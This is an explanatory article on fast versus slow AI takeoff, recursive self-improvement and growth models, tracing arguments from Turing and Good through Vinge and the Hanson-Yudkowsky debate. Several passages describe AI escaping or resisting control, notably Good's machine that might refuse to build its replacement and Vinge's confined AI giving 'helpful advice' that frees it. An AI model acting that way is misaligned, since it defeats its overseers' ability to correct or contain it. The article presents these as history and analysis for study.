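# Fast and slow AI takeoff: the debate over recursive self-improvement and how its early warnings were received

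## What "takeoff" means and how its speed is defined

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff, which some writers call a hard takeoff or "foom", is so quick that people can barely react. Depending on the author, that means anything from hours to about a year. In a slow (or soft) takeoff, AI has large, visible effects for years before the most extreme change arrives. It is slow only compared with a fast takeoff. According to the textbook chapter *Takeoff*, Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher most closely associated with the slow view, has compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster.

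### An AI that helps to build AI

People expect a takeoff because of a feedback loop. Building a better AI system is largely intellectual work: someone thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code, runs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. An AI that can do part of this work makes the next system better or brings it sooner, and that system can then do a larger part. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for a chain in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third. The term covers both a program that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new program, and it still applies when people do almost all of the work or when the gains soon fade. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define the dramatic case, an intelligence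 explosion, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

AI might drive the loop by designing better chips, making training more efficient, or improving the ordinary software through which a model uses tools. A new chip requires years of manufacturing and construction, while a better algorithm can be used in further research almost immediately, which is why Chan and colleagues concentrate on software.

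Better chips already power the tools engineers use to design chips, so feedback between a technology and its own design is not new. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI differs in how much of the work the machine takes over. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. With research fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

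This loop does not guarantee an explosion. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments use up computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on whether the automated workforce grows fast enough to outweigh these limits. Economists and AI researchers use growth models to try to work this out.

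Ord highlights the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, too short for most listeners to notice. In AI development, a step can last months or years.

### Why the speed matters for safety

Developers now deal with faulty AI largely by trial and error. For example, users find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions), and the developer fixes it in the next version. This can continue in a slow takeoff. In a fast one, the *Takeoff* chapter points out, developers might have to fix every such flaw before they deploy the system, because it could become too powerful to modify safely before they had a fix ready. Ord similarly notes that if each release is only somewhat better than the last, society can observe moderately dangerous systems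 and learn from the damage they do, whereas one very large jump would skip those systems.

Governments also need time to reach agreements, and many defences involve physical work. For example, Chan and colleagues write that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, whereas people must manufacture, ship and inject each dose of vaccine. They are less worried about this mismatch in cybersecurity, where attack and defence could both move at machine speed. Faster progress would also make it harder for rivals to keep up. A company three months behind the leader is a close competitor today. If progress ran ten times faster, that gap would equal two and a half years of progress at the current pace, and Ord expects such gaps to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

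A slower takeoff is probably safer overall, but not unambiguously so, according to *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*. One complication is that a long transition gives more groups time to build powerful systems of their own, and some of those groups will be careless.

### Four questions inside one word

"Fast or slow?" runs together four questions:

- How long does the transition take?
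- Does ability jump, or does it climb smoothly?
- Does one project pull ahead, or does the whole economy speed up together?
- When does the transition begin?

Forecasters who measure takeoff as a length of time choose different start and end points. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the group's estimate for this period as 1.5 years at full speed. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models takeoffs, starts from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value. The essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports Davidson's forecast as about three years from there to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Both forecasts could be right, because they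 cover different periods.

Smoothness is separate from speed. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes a measure of progress substantially above what the past trend would predict. Grace measures the size of the jump in years of earlier progress. A steep but smooth rise therefore contains no discontinuity. The essay on Davidson's model compares such a rise to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away. Smoothness helps with prediction and makes safety tests on today's systems a better guide to future ones, but it does not by itself give anyone more time.

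On the third question, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky expected a single system to outgrow the rest of the world's ability to control it, while Hanson thought it unlikely that any one project would get so far ahead. Hanson has still argued that AI could make the world economy double on a timescale of months, as *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* records, so the "slow" label people often give him is misleading.

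In this field, "timelines" refers to when the transition begins. Many newcomers hear "slow takeoff" as a claim about timelines, that powerful AI is far off. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that the truth may be closer to the reverse. If AI contributes to AI research throughout, the smooth path could reach the end sooner than a path on which nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until late. A long wait can also precede a short, smooth takeoff. One commenter on that essay imagined that superintelligence needs only about three times as much training computation as the first AI able to transform the world. Ordinary growth in computing could then close the gap in a year, however many decades the first system had taken. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* discusses another combination, an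 early start followed by a gradual climb.

### Clocks, output and compressed years

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. On this scale, the AI Futures Project and Davidson both forecast a moderate takeoff. The scale is useful because institutions care about how much time they have. But the start of a takeoff is hard to date, since AI will surpass people at some tasks long before others, and no single day will mark the arrival of "human level". Tobias Baumann, another writer on AI risk, has therefore proposed tracking how quickly autonomous AI's share of economic activity rises.

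Christiano also defines takeoff speed by economic growth. Under the test that accompanied his 2018 argument for a gradual takeoff, the takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years must end before the one year begins, because otherwise any one-year doubling would fall within a four-year doubling and every takeoff would count as slow. A takeoff that fails the test is fast. This leaves a gap, since output might never double within a year. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* has a separate label, "no takeoff", for the view that growth never becomes very high.

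A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would break a pattern in economic growth that has held for about five thousand years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched estimates of past world output for any doubling that was not preceded by another taking at most four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a likely one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the data for those millennia are sparse.

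*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that world output is a poor gauge of technology, because a fast-growing sector barely affects the total while it is small. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose the part of the economy that AI drives quadruples every year while everything else grows by 3%. By the time the AI part is about half the size of the rest, total output is about to double within a year, but it has risen by only about two-thirds over the previous four years. Christiano's test would classify this as a fast takeoff, even though the technology's growth rate never changed. A second objection, associated with the essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, is that AI could push events past a point of no return before growth picks up, in which case the test's result would come too late to be useful.

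Recent work more often measures takeoff speed by how many years of AI progress, at the recent rate, would happen in one year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates about a 60% chance that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. The researchers have little confidence in the exact figures, which rest partly on guesswork. For comparison, ChatGPT came out three years after GPT-2, a 2019 language model that few people outside the field ever used.

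Some predictions of rapid progress cover technology in general, not just AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. AI can advance faster than other technologies, because better algorithms need only computers, while a new medicine also needs trials on patients.

All of these measures leave out how much people can get done in the time available. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring takeoff speed by how much useful AI safety work can be done before superintelligence. If AI tools made every researcher a hundred times as effective, they could do in ten days what now takes nearly three years. This definition is probably the closest to what matters for safety, but it is also the hardest to measure, and few forecasts use it.

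### One trajectory, several verdicts

Suppose world output has been growing by 3% a year. Then AI spreads through offices and laboratories, and output grows by 15% a year for three years. At the start of the fourth year, AI matches people in every field. During that year it makes ten years' worth of progress through many small improvements and doubles world output. By the end of the year it is far beyond human ability.

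| Measure | What it picks out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's clock | About a year from human level to far beyond | Moderate |
| Christiano's doubling test | Output up 57% over the four years before it doubles in one | Fast |
| Years of progress in one | Ten, a pace to which Forethought gives about a 20% chance | Fast |
| Grace's discontinuity | Many small advances and no single large one | No discontinuity |
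| Visible effects beforehand | Three years of growth at five times the usual rate | Slow |

Small changes to the story would alter some of the results. If output had grown 25% a year in the first three years, it would have doubled before the fourth year began, and the takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test, even though AI had exactly the same abilities on every date. If a shortage of factories held growth in the fourth year to 60% and delayed the first one-year doubling, output would still have more than doubled over the four years, so the takeoff would again count as slow. If a single discovery had supplied most of the ten years' progress, Grace would count a discontinuity of several years, but the length of time Bostrom measures would not change.

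It therefore helps to ask anyone who predicts a fast or slow takeoff what they are timing, and which start and end points they are using. Several commenters on the "terrible term" essay would drop "fast" and "slow" and name the unit of time instead, as in "a months-long takeoff". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement among AI forecasters to differences in what they forecast: some forecast what AI can do, others its deployment or its effect on society. They also find that substantial disagreement remains when all forecasters use the same definition.

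### How a fast takeoff could come about

Part of what survives is a disagreement about mechanism. Writers who expect a fast takeoff have had at least four different stories in mind:

- A program rewrites itself. One AI becomes good enough at programming to improve its own design, uses the improved design to find further improvements, and outgrows everyone else's ability to control it. This is the original "foom". Eric Drexler, who expects AI to develop as a collection of specialised services, replies that self-improvement comes in degrees. At one extreme the whole world works on improving a system, at the other a system improves only itself, and real development can sit anywhere between.
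- One insight is missing. Researchers have everything they need except a single idea, and when someone finds it AI leaps from below human level to far above. Bostrom raised this possibility. The reply in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* is that it fits badly with decades of steady progress and with the complexity of human intelligence.
- The hardware is already in place. The world has enough computers to run a great many powerful AI systems before anyone has written the software, a situation that researchers call a hardware overhang. Once one such system exists, a large number can follow almost at once.
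- AI takes over the research workforce. A company uses AI systems in place of its human researchers, and the enlarged workforce builds better systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the case that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating in this way even if the stock of chips stayed the same.

These scenarios can combine. For instance, a missing insight would have a much larger effect if there were idle hardware. The scenarios differ most in how much warning they would give. A lone discovery might give none. A company that hands its research over to AI does so task by task, and its own staff can measure how much of the work AI does and how fast progress is going. Most recent work concerns this last scenario, partly because leading AI companies now say they aim to automate their research.

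## 1951 to 1993: the first arguments for an intelligence explosion

The oldest of these mechanisms is a machine that designs a better machine, and the worry behind it is nearly as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had set out the basic principles of computation, gave a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme. Turing (1951) argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that people should then expect the machines to take control. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's warnings from that year. Turing thought that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the human species should feel "greatly humbled".

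In an early remark, the mathematician John von Neumann described technological progress speeding up towards an "essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, traces the remark to a 1958 tribute. Like the two warnings above, it does not involve machines that design other machines.

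### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good added recursive self-improvement to the argument. He had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, and the two had discussed intelligent machines at the time, according to the filmmaker James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early version of the argument. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but the baby's ancestors were human for only about a million of those years. Good concluded that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate this machine, teach it about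 its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance far faster than it ever had. Good guessed that the date would be 1978.

The famous version came three years later, in a paper mostly about how brains work. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for the argument, which runs as follows:

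1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same, and the gains would be large enough, again and again, to keep the process going.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

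The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which Good did not spell out. The third step is fairly secure. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a far better designer should be able to improve on it, unless no better design exists. But we can't tell from the definition how large the improvement will be, or whether the next one will match it.

If each machine designs a successor with 20% more design ability, that ability grows more than tenfold in thirteen generations and keeps growing. But if ideas run short and the gain halves each generation, from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, ability never rises 50% above its starting point, even though every machine still designs a better one.

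Good's reasons for confidence mostly concern the first step past human level. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had seen no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people could make human brains more easily by having children. In a passage that Barrat quotes, Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. That is a reason to expect the first ultraintelligent machine soon after a human-level one, but it has little bearing on the tenth or hundredth improvement after that. Good had been more careful in a 1962 essay, where he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling and that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, though he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. An editor's note to the essay added that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good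 artificial intelligence for a very long time.

### From survival to extinction

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But Good was relying on the machine to explain how to control it, and people could trust that explanation only if the machine was already cooperative.

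He had written in 1962 that such a machine, if selfish, might refuse to design a better one to replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

By 1998 Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He wrote this in a short third-person autobiography for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. He thought that, because of international competition, people could not prevent the machines from taking over. He no longer expected people to benefit, but he gave no sign of doubting that the machines would come. Nobody read the text aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat learned of it only after Good's death, from Good's longtime assistant Leslie Pendleton. One short document is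 weak evidence, but it is in Good's own words, and Pendleton had remembered his change of mind before she found the page.

Both of his dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine, but he did better on the design. He expected the first one to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

### Two years, one year, six months

Good compared his machine with any single person, but thousands of people work on improving computers. Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, set separate milestones for matching one person and matching a whole research community. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) described a machine with roughly one person's problem-solving ability in fields such as science. At the next milestone, machines would match the whole computer science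 community, and at the last, they would exceed it many times over.

To estimate the time between the last two, he assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years, and that twice as many researchers would make it double twice as fast. Let *c* be the size of the research community, people and machines together, and *x* the computing power per dollar. Both start at 1. *R* is the yearly spending on AI researchers. Then:

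d*c*/d*t* = *R* *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* *c*, where *A* = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173

In the first equation, money and cheap computing produce more researchers. In the second, more researchers make computing cheaper. Together they give:

d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2

Because of the squared term, once *c* is large, doubling the research community roughly quadruples the speed at which it grows, and *c* reaches infinity on a finite date. If a year's spending would buy the equivalent of the entire human research community at the starting price, this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes a little over 21, less than five times as long as with the full amount.

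Ord gives a simpler version that leaves out the money. Suppose AI does all the research behind faster computers, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run on the faster computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year, and the one after that six months.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
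| Second | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| Third | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| Fourth | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 times |
| Tenth | 34 hours | 3.996 years | 1,024 times |

The total never passes four years, because each doubling uses up half of the time that remains.

Solomonoff did not believe the infinity his equations produced, because equations that give one, he wrote, have usually stopped being valid before that point. The assumption most likely to fail was that the cost of computing would keep falling, since past declines had depended on a series of new technologies from the vacuum tube to the integrated circuit. He expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in about eleven years. Even that, he warned, would be like presenting people with relativity, aeroplanes, lasers, computers and the rest of a century's advances in a single year.

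The halving example also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, but chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to keep up their pace. If each doubling took 50% more thought than the one before, the series would end at eight years instead of four. If each took twice as much thought as the one before, every doubling would last two years and there would be no explosion.

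Some of the work also isn't thinking. Suppose each doubling needs an additional three months in a factory, which greater intelligence cannot shorten. Ten doublings then take six and a half years, and the pace settles at about one every three months. At that pace, computers would still become sixteen times faster every year, but their speed would never become infinite because, as Ord proved, that requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

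### How much speed-up is enough

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for the weakest assumptions under which computing power would still become infinite in a finite time. He first assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, but judged this "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often just makes old knowledge obsolete. He then weakened the assumption step by step. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential, but if it rises with the square of knowledge, it still becomes infinite in a finite time.

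*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) then closed most of the gap between the two. When knowledge *x* grows at the rate *x*ᵖ, any power *p* above 1 makes it infinite in a finite time. This takes one unit of time with *p* = 2 and a hundred with *p* = 1.01.

To illustrate the result, suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to produce its successor, and faster generations take proportionately less time.

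- If the *n*th generation is *n* times as fast as the first, the waits are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. They add up without limit. A hundred generations take about ten years.
- If the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast, the waits are 2 years, 6 months, under 3 months, 6 weeks and so on. The whole endless series fits into about 3.3 years.

Moravec's threshold is only just above the first case. A speed-up of *n* (log *n*)² is enough, but *n* log *n* is not. The improvements can get smaller with each generation. In the second case, the hundredth generation is only 2% faster than the ninety-ninth. Good's fourth step can therefore still hold if the gains do not shrink too quickly and each one shortens the wait for the next.

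Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, objected to the infinity. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, he found it hard to explain how one could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He preferred growth at the rate *x* log *x*, by analogy with a computer network that is worth log *n* to each of its *n* users, and so *n* log *n* in all. Growth at this rate keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity in finite time.

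Kurzweil was probably right about the infinity, but that makes little difference to the forecast. In the halving example, progress could stop after ten doublings, and computers would still have become a thousand times faster in four years. Sandberg similarly argues that a singularity in a growth model shows where the model stops applying, and that the model is better judged by how well it fits the period before that.

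In the 1999 mailing-list thread *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney raised a more damaging objection. He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and ever larger numbers of people and computers would be hard to coordinate. Unlike physical limits, diminishing returns could slow the process from the start. Another participant complained that exercises like Moravec's were attempts to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth.

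### Vinge's singularity

Moravec named his equations after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge dates his first printed piece on the singularity to a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine. He set out his full argument ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

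Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, or a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three routes depended largely on better hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate, and Vinge based his dates on that trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He admitted that the amount of computing power needed was uncertain. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that existing computers were ten billion times too weak.

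Vinge used Good's mechanism and added an argument about speed. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap. Vinge expected the trigger to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, who might think they were only adjusting a few parameters. He thought the world would be in a "Post-Human era" a month or two later, or a day or two later.

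Vinge thought Good had avoided the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He did not expect anyone to prevent its creation. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. Good gave much the same reason in 1998. This is a plausible account of rivalry, but Vinge did not test it against any real attempt to restrict a technology, and the ban he mentions comes from the novel *Dune*.

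Eric Drexler had proposed using superhuman machines safely by confining them physically or building rules into them. Vinge rejected both proposals. He argued that a confined mind running a million times faster than its keepers would experience nearly two years for each minute of theirs, and that over years of its own time it could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. Rules strict enough to be safe, he argued, would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

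Vinge had hoped that the third route, which he called intelligence amplification, would be safer. It also seemed easier than building AI, since it starts from a mind that already works, and he suggested modest first projects such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. But he ended up unsure that it was safer, because amplified people would keep the competitive instincts that evolution gave them, and a machine built from scratch might be kinder.

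### Readers without a research programme

For three decades the idea was most successful in popular writing. Good wrote in 1965 that his remarks on such machines might seem fanciful but were "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction" (quoted in Barrat). Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* presented the argument to a mass readership in 1968. According to Vinge, science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the idea's effects on their work, because their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future.

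Many people read Good's argument without its warning. Barrat found that writers who quote the famous paragraph almost always leave out the proviso about docility and the opening sentence about survival. The quotation in Sandberg's survey, for example, stops just before the proviso, although Vinge included it when he quoted Good.

The idea received little careful criticism until 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's essay, among them Good, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that the singularity had been the topic of thousands of conversations, but these rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it properly. Thirteen people replied, and a two-week debate on a mailing list followed. The term's ambiguity also made discussion harder. Sandberg later counted nine meanings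 of "technological singularity" in the literature, from accelerating change in general to infinite progress in finite time.

AI researchers had little evidence about self-improvement to work with. Solomonoff reported in 1985 that the General Problem Solver, a well-known early AI program, had failed to improve its own methods, and that Eurisko, a program that had done well in several other areas, could not devise good rules of thumb for itself. No machine could complete even one round of self-improvement, so nobody could measure how large the gains were or whether they shrank from one round to the next. Solomonoff also complained that too few people were working on general theories of intelligence, and that the commercial success of expert systems, programs built from specialists' knowledge of one field, had drawn bright graduate students away. His own position in the field cannot have helped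 his case. His paper came out in a management journal, and Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, recalls that he championed probability in AI during decades when it was unpopular.

Economists had the mathematics to describe explosive growth but tended to treat it as a fault in a model. Sandberg found that they usually seemed to choose equations that ruled it out, and that some explicitly required that knowledge not become infinite in finite time. He thought this too strict, since a model can describe the coming decades well without holding forever. Recent economic models of automated AI research rely on a step that Solomonoff took in 1985, letting better technology enlarge the research workforce that produces it, but Ord still describes the work of Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil as little known.

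Hanson's 1998 invitees also included Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, then a teenager, later based his own case for a fast takeoff on Good's argument.

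## 2000 to 2013: the case for a takeoff in days or weeks, and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky's first version of the argument, from 1996, was the halving series, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before. By 2008 he had dropped it because he had decided that hardware trends could not be used to predict dates, since the amount of hardware a mind needs depends on how well it is designed. The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), suspects that the halving series is a poor way to teach the idea of an intelligence explosion, because an intelligent newcomer soon thinks of reasons why chips would stop improving and concludes that the whole idea has failed.

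The version that replaced it was mostly about software, and Yudkowsky meant to act on it. In 2006 the Singularity Institute, which grew out of his ideas in 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was seeking money to build its own self-improving AI.

Hanson was Yudkowsky's main opponent. They argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, from June to December 2008, and on stage at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange in more than 700 pages. They agreed on a good deal, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1%, and believed that Yudkowsky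 put it above 10%. Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean a takeoff that lasted weeks or hours.

### An optimiser that can edit itself

Yudkowsky measures a mind's power by how small a target it can hit in a large space of possibilities. Car parts assembled at random would almost never roll, let alone carry passengers, but an engineer can find one of the rare arrangements that works. Natural selection also finds rare arrangements that work, though much more slowly and without foresight, so Yudkowsky counts both evolution and human intelligence as "optimisation processes".

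Yudkowsky then separates the optimiser from the things it improves. Evolution made butterflies and cats, but a better cat doesn't improve natural selection. A few of evolution's products did change the process itself, such as sexual reproduction, which lets useful genes from different ancestors combine. Human invention is similar. Each discovery makes others easier, and writing and science have improved how people think, but the brain itself is much the same as it was when farming began. On this view, all accelerating progress so far has come from optimisers that hardly changed. An AI that understood its own design and could rewrite it would be the first optimiser with no fixed part, and he sees no reason to expect the old growth curves to continue past that point.

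In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he illustrates the difference with a friend who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. The friend's income from the bond never rises. If the friend reinvested every payment at the same rate, the income would reach about $5,700 a year after 50 years. In symbols, output that grows as *y* = *mt* under a fixed optimiser follows d*y*/d*t* = *my* once it feeds back into the optimiser, so growth becomes exponential instead of linear.

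Hanson replied that if changes to the optimiser matter most, as this theory holds, growth should have accelerated most when those changes happened, and he could not find that pattern. Perhaps two of the five most dramatic events in one list from the fossil record involve changes to evolution itself. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farming. Scientific thinking came and went in many places before industry existed. Hanson attributes farming to a slow build-up of know-how about plants and animals, and industry to networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

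Yudkowsky answered that growth figures measure the wrong thing. In his example, a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better drives out the old kind, but the same supply of rabbits may then support fewer wolves, so the population falls even though evolution has produced a better hunter. The point is fair for wolves, but it leaves the theory hard to test. When Hanson asked what data could support the theory, if not the historical record, Yudkowsky said he needed a close fit to data only for precise forecasts, and that he was asking easier, qualitative questions.

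### UberTool and the computer mouse

Hanson opened the November exchange by imagining a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and use each round of tools to build better ones, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance. He noted that tools often improve one another, but that the resulting bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

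The nearest thing to a real UberTool was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would make a team better at building computer tools. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had a self-improving loop, a skilled team and roughly the right tools, years before anyone else. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson thought Engelbart had lacked the thousands of small improvements that most tools need, not some key idea. These improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users, which a secretive company does not have.

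Yudkowsky answered in *Recursion, Magic* that a computer mouse isn't recursive enough. It might make people 10% better at some tasks, a few of which advance computing, but people still do most of the work. The outcome might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed modern office workers were only 10% more productive than those of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that most of their extra productivity was irrelevant because it did not go into making still better tools.

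He gave a numerical example of self-improvement with shrinking gains. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and programmers can run it on itself. Suppose this makes it 20% faster, so that it can search for further improvements 20% longer. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

EURISKO, the program by Douglas Lenat that Solomonoff had found disappointing, came closer to real self-improvement. It could revise its own rules of thumb and the rules it used to revise them. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human opponent. But each round of changes led to too few new ones, and its progress stalled. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat thought it knew too little, and went on to build Cyc, a vast database of facts entered by hand.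 Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible.

Hanson also disliked the phrase "not recursive enough". In the discussion of *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he objected that if recursion means an extra power in the growth equation, a system either has it or lacks it. Häggström illustrates the problem with word processors. If writing takes up 2% of research time, even a perfect word processor can save only 2%. Similarly, if an AI's thinking makes up 90% of the work, infinitely fast thinking would make research only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before. The AI might find ways to speed up that tenth as well, but then researchers with better word processors might be able to do the same. Häggström found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book, but was unsure that Yudkowsky had answered this objection.

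Engelbart's loop therefore seems to differ from an AI's in degree, and a fast takeoff needs the AI to do nearly all of the research. Yudkowsky came close to accepting this in *Hard Takeoff*, where he expected the real explosion to begin once an AI knew AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard AI textbook. One reader drew the awkward conclusion that people might have years or decades of warning before an AI became that good.

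### Just below critical and just above it

In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Whether the reaction keeps going depends on *k*, the average number of further splits that each split causes. If *k* is 0.9994, one split leads to about 1,700 in all before the chain dies out, but if *k* is 1.0006, the reaction keeps growing. Fermi had a control rod pulled out in small steps, and each time the radiation rose and levelled off. Then he had it pulled out another twelve inches, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down.

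*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* uses this story to argue that a steady process can produce an abrupt change. An observer who knew only the earlier readings would have expected another plateau. Yudkowsky suggests asking the same question about a self-improving AI, namely how many further improvements each improvement leads to on average.

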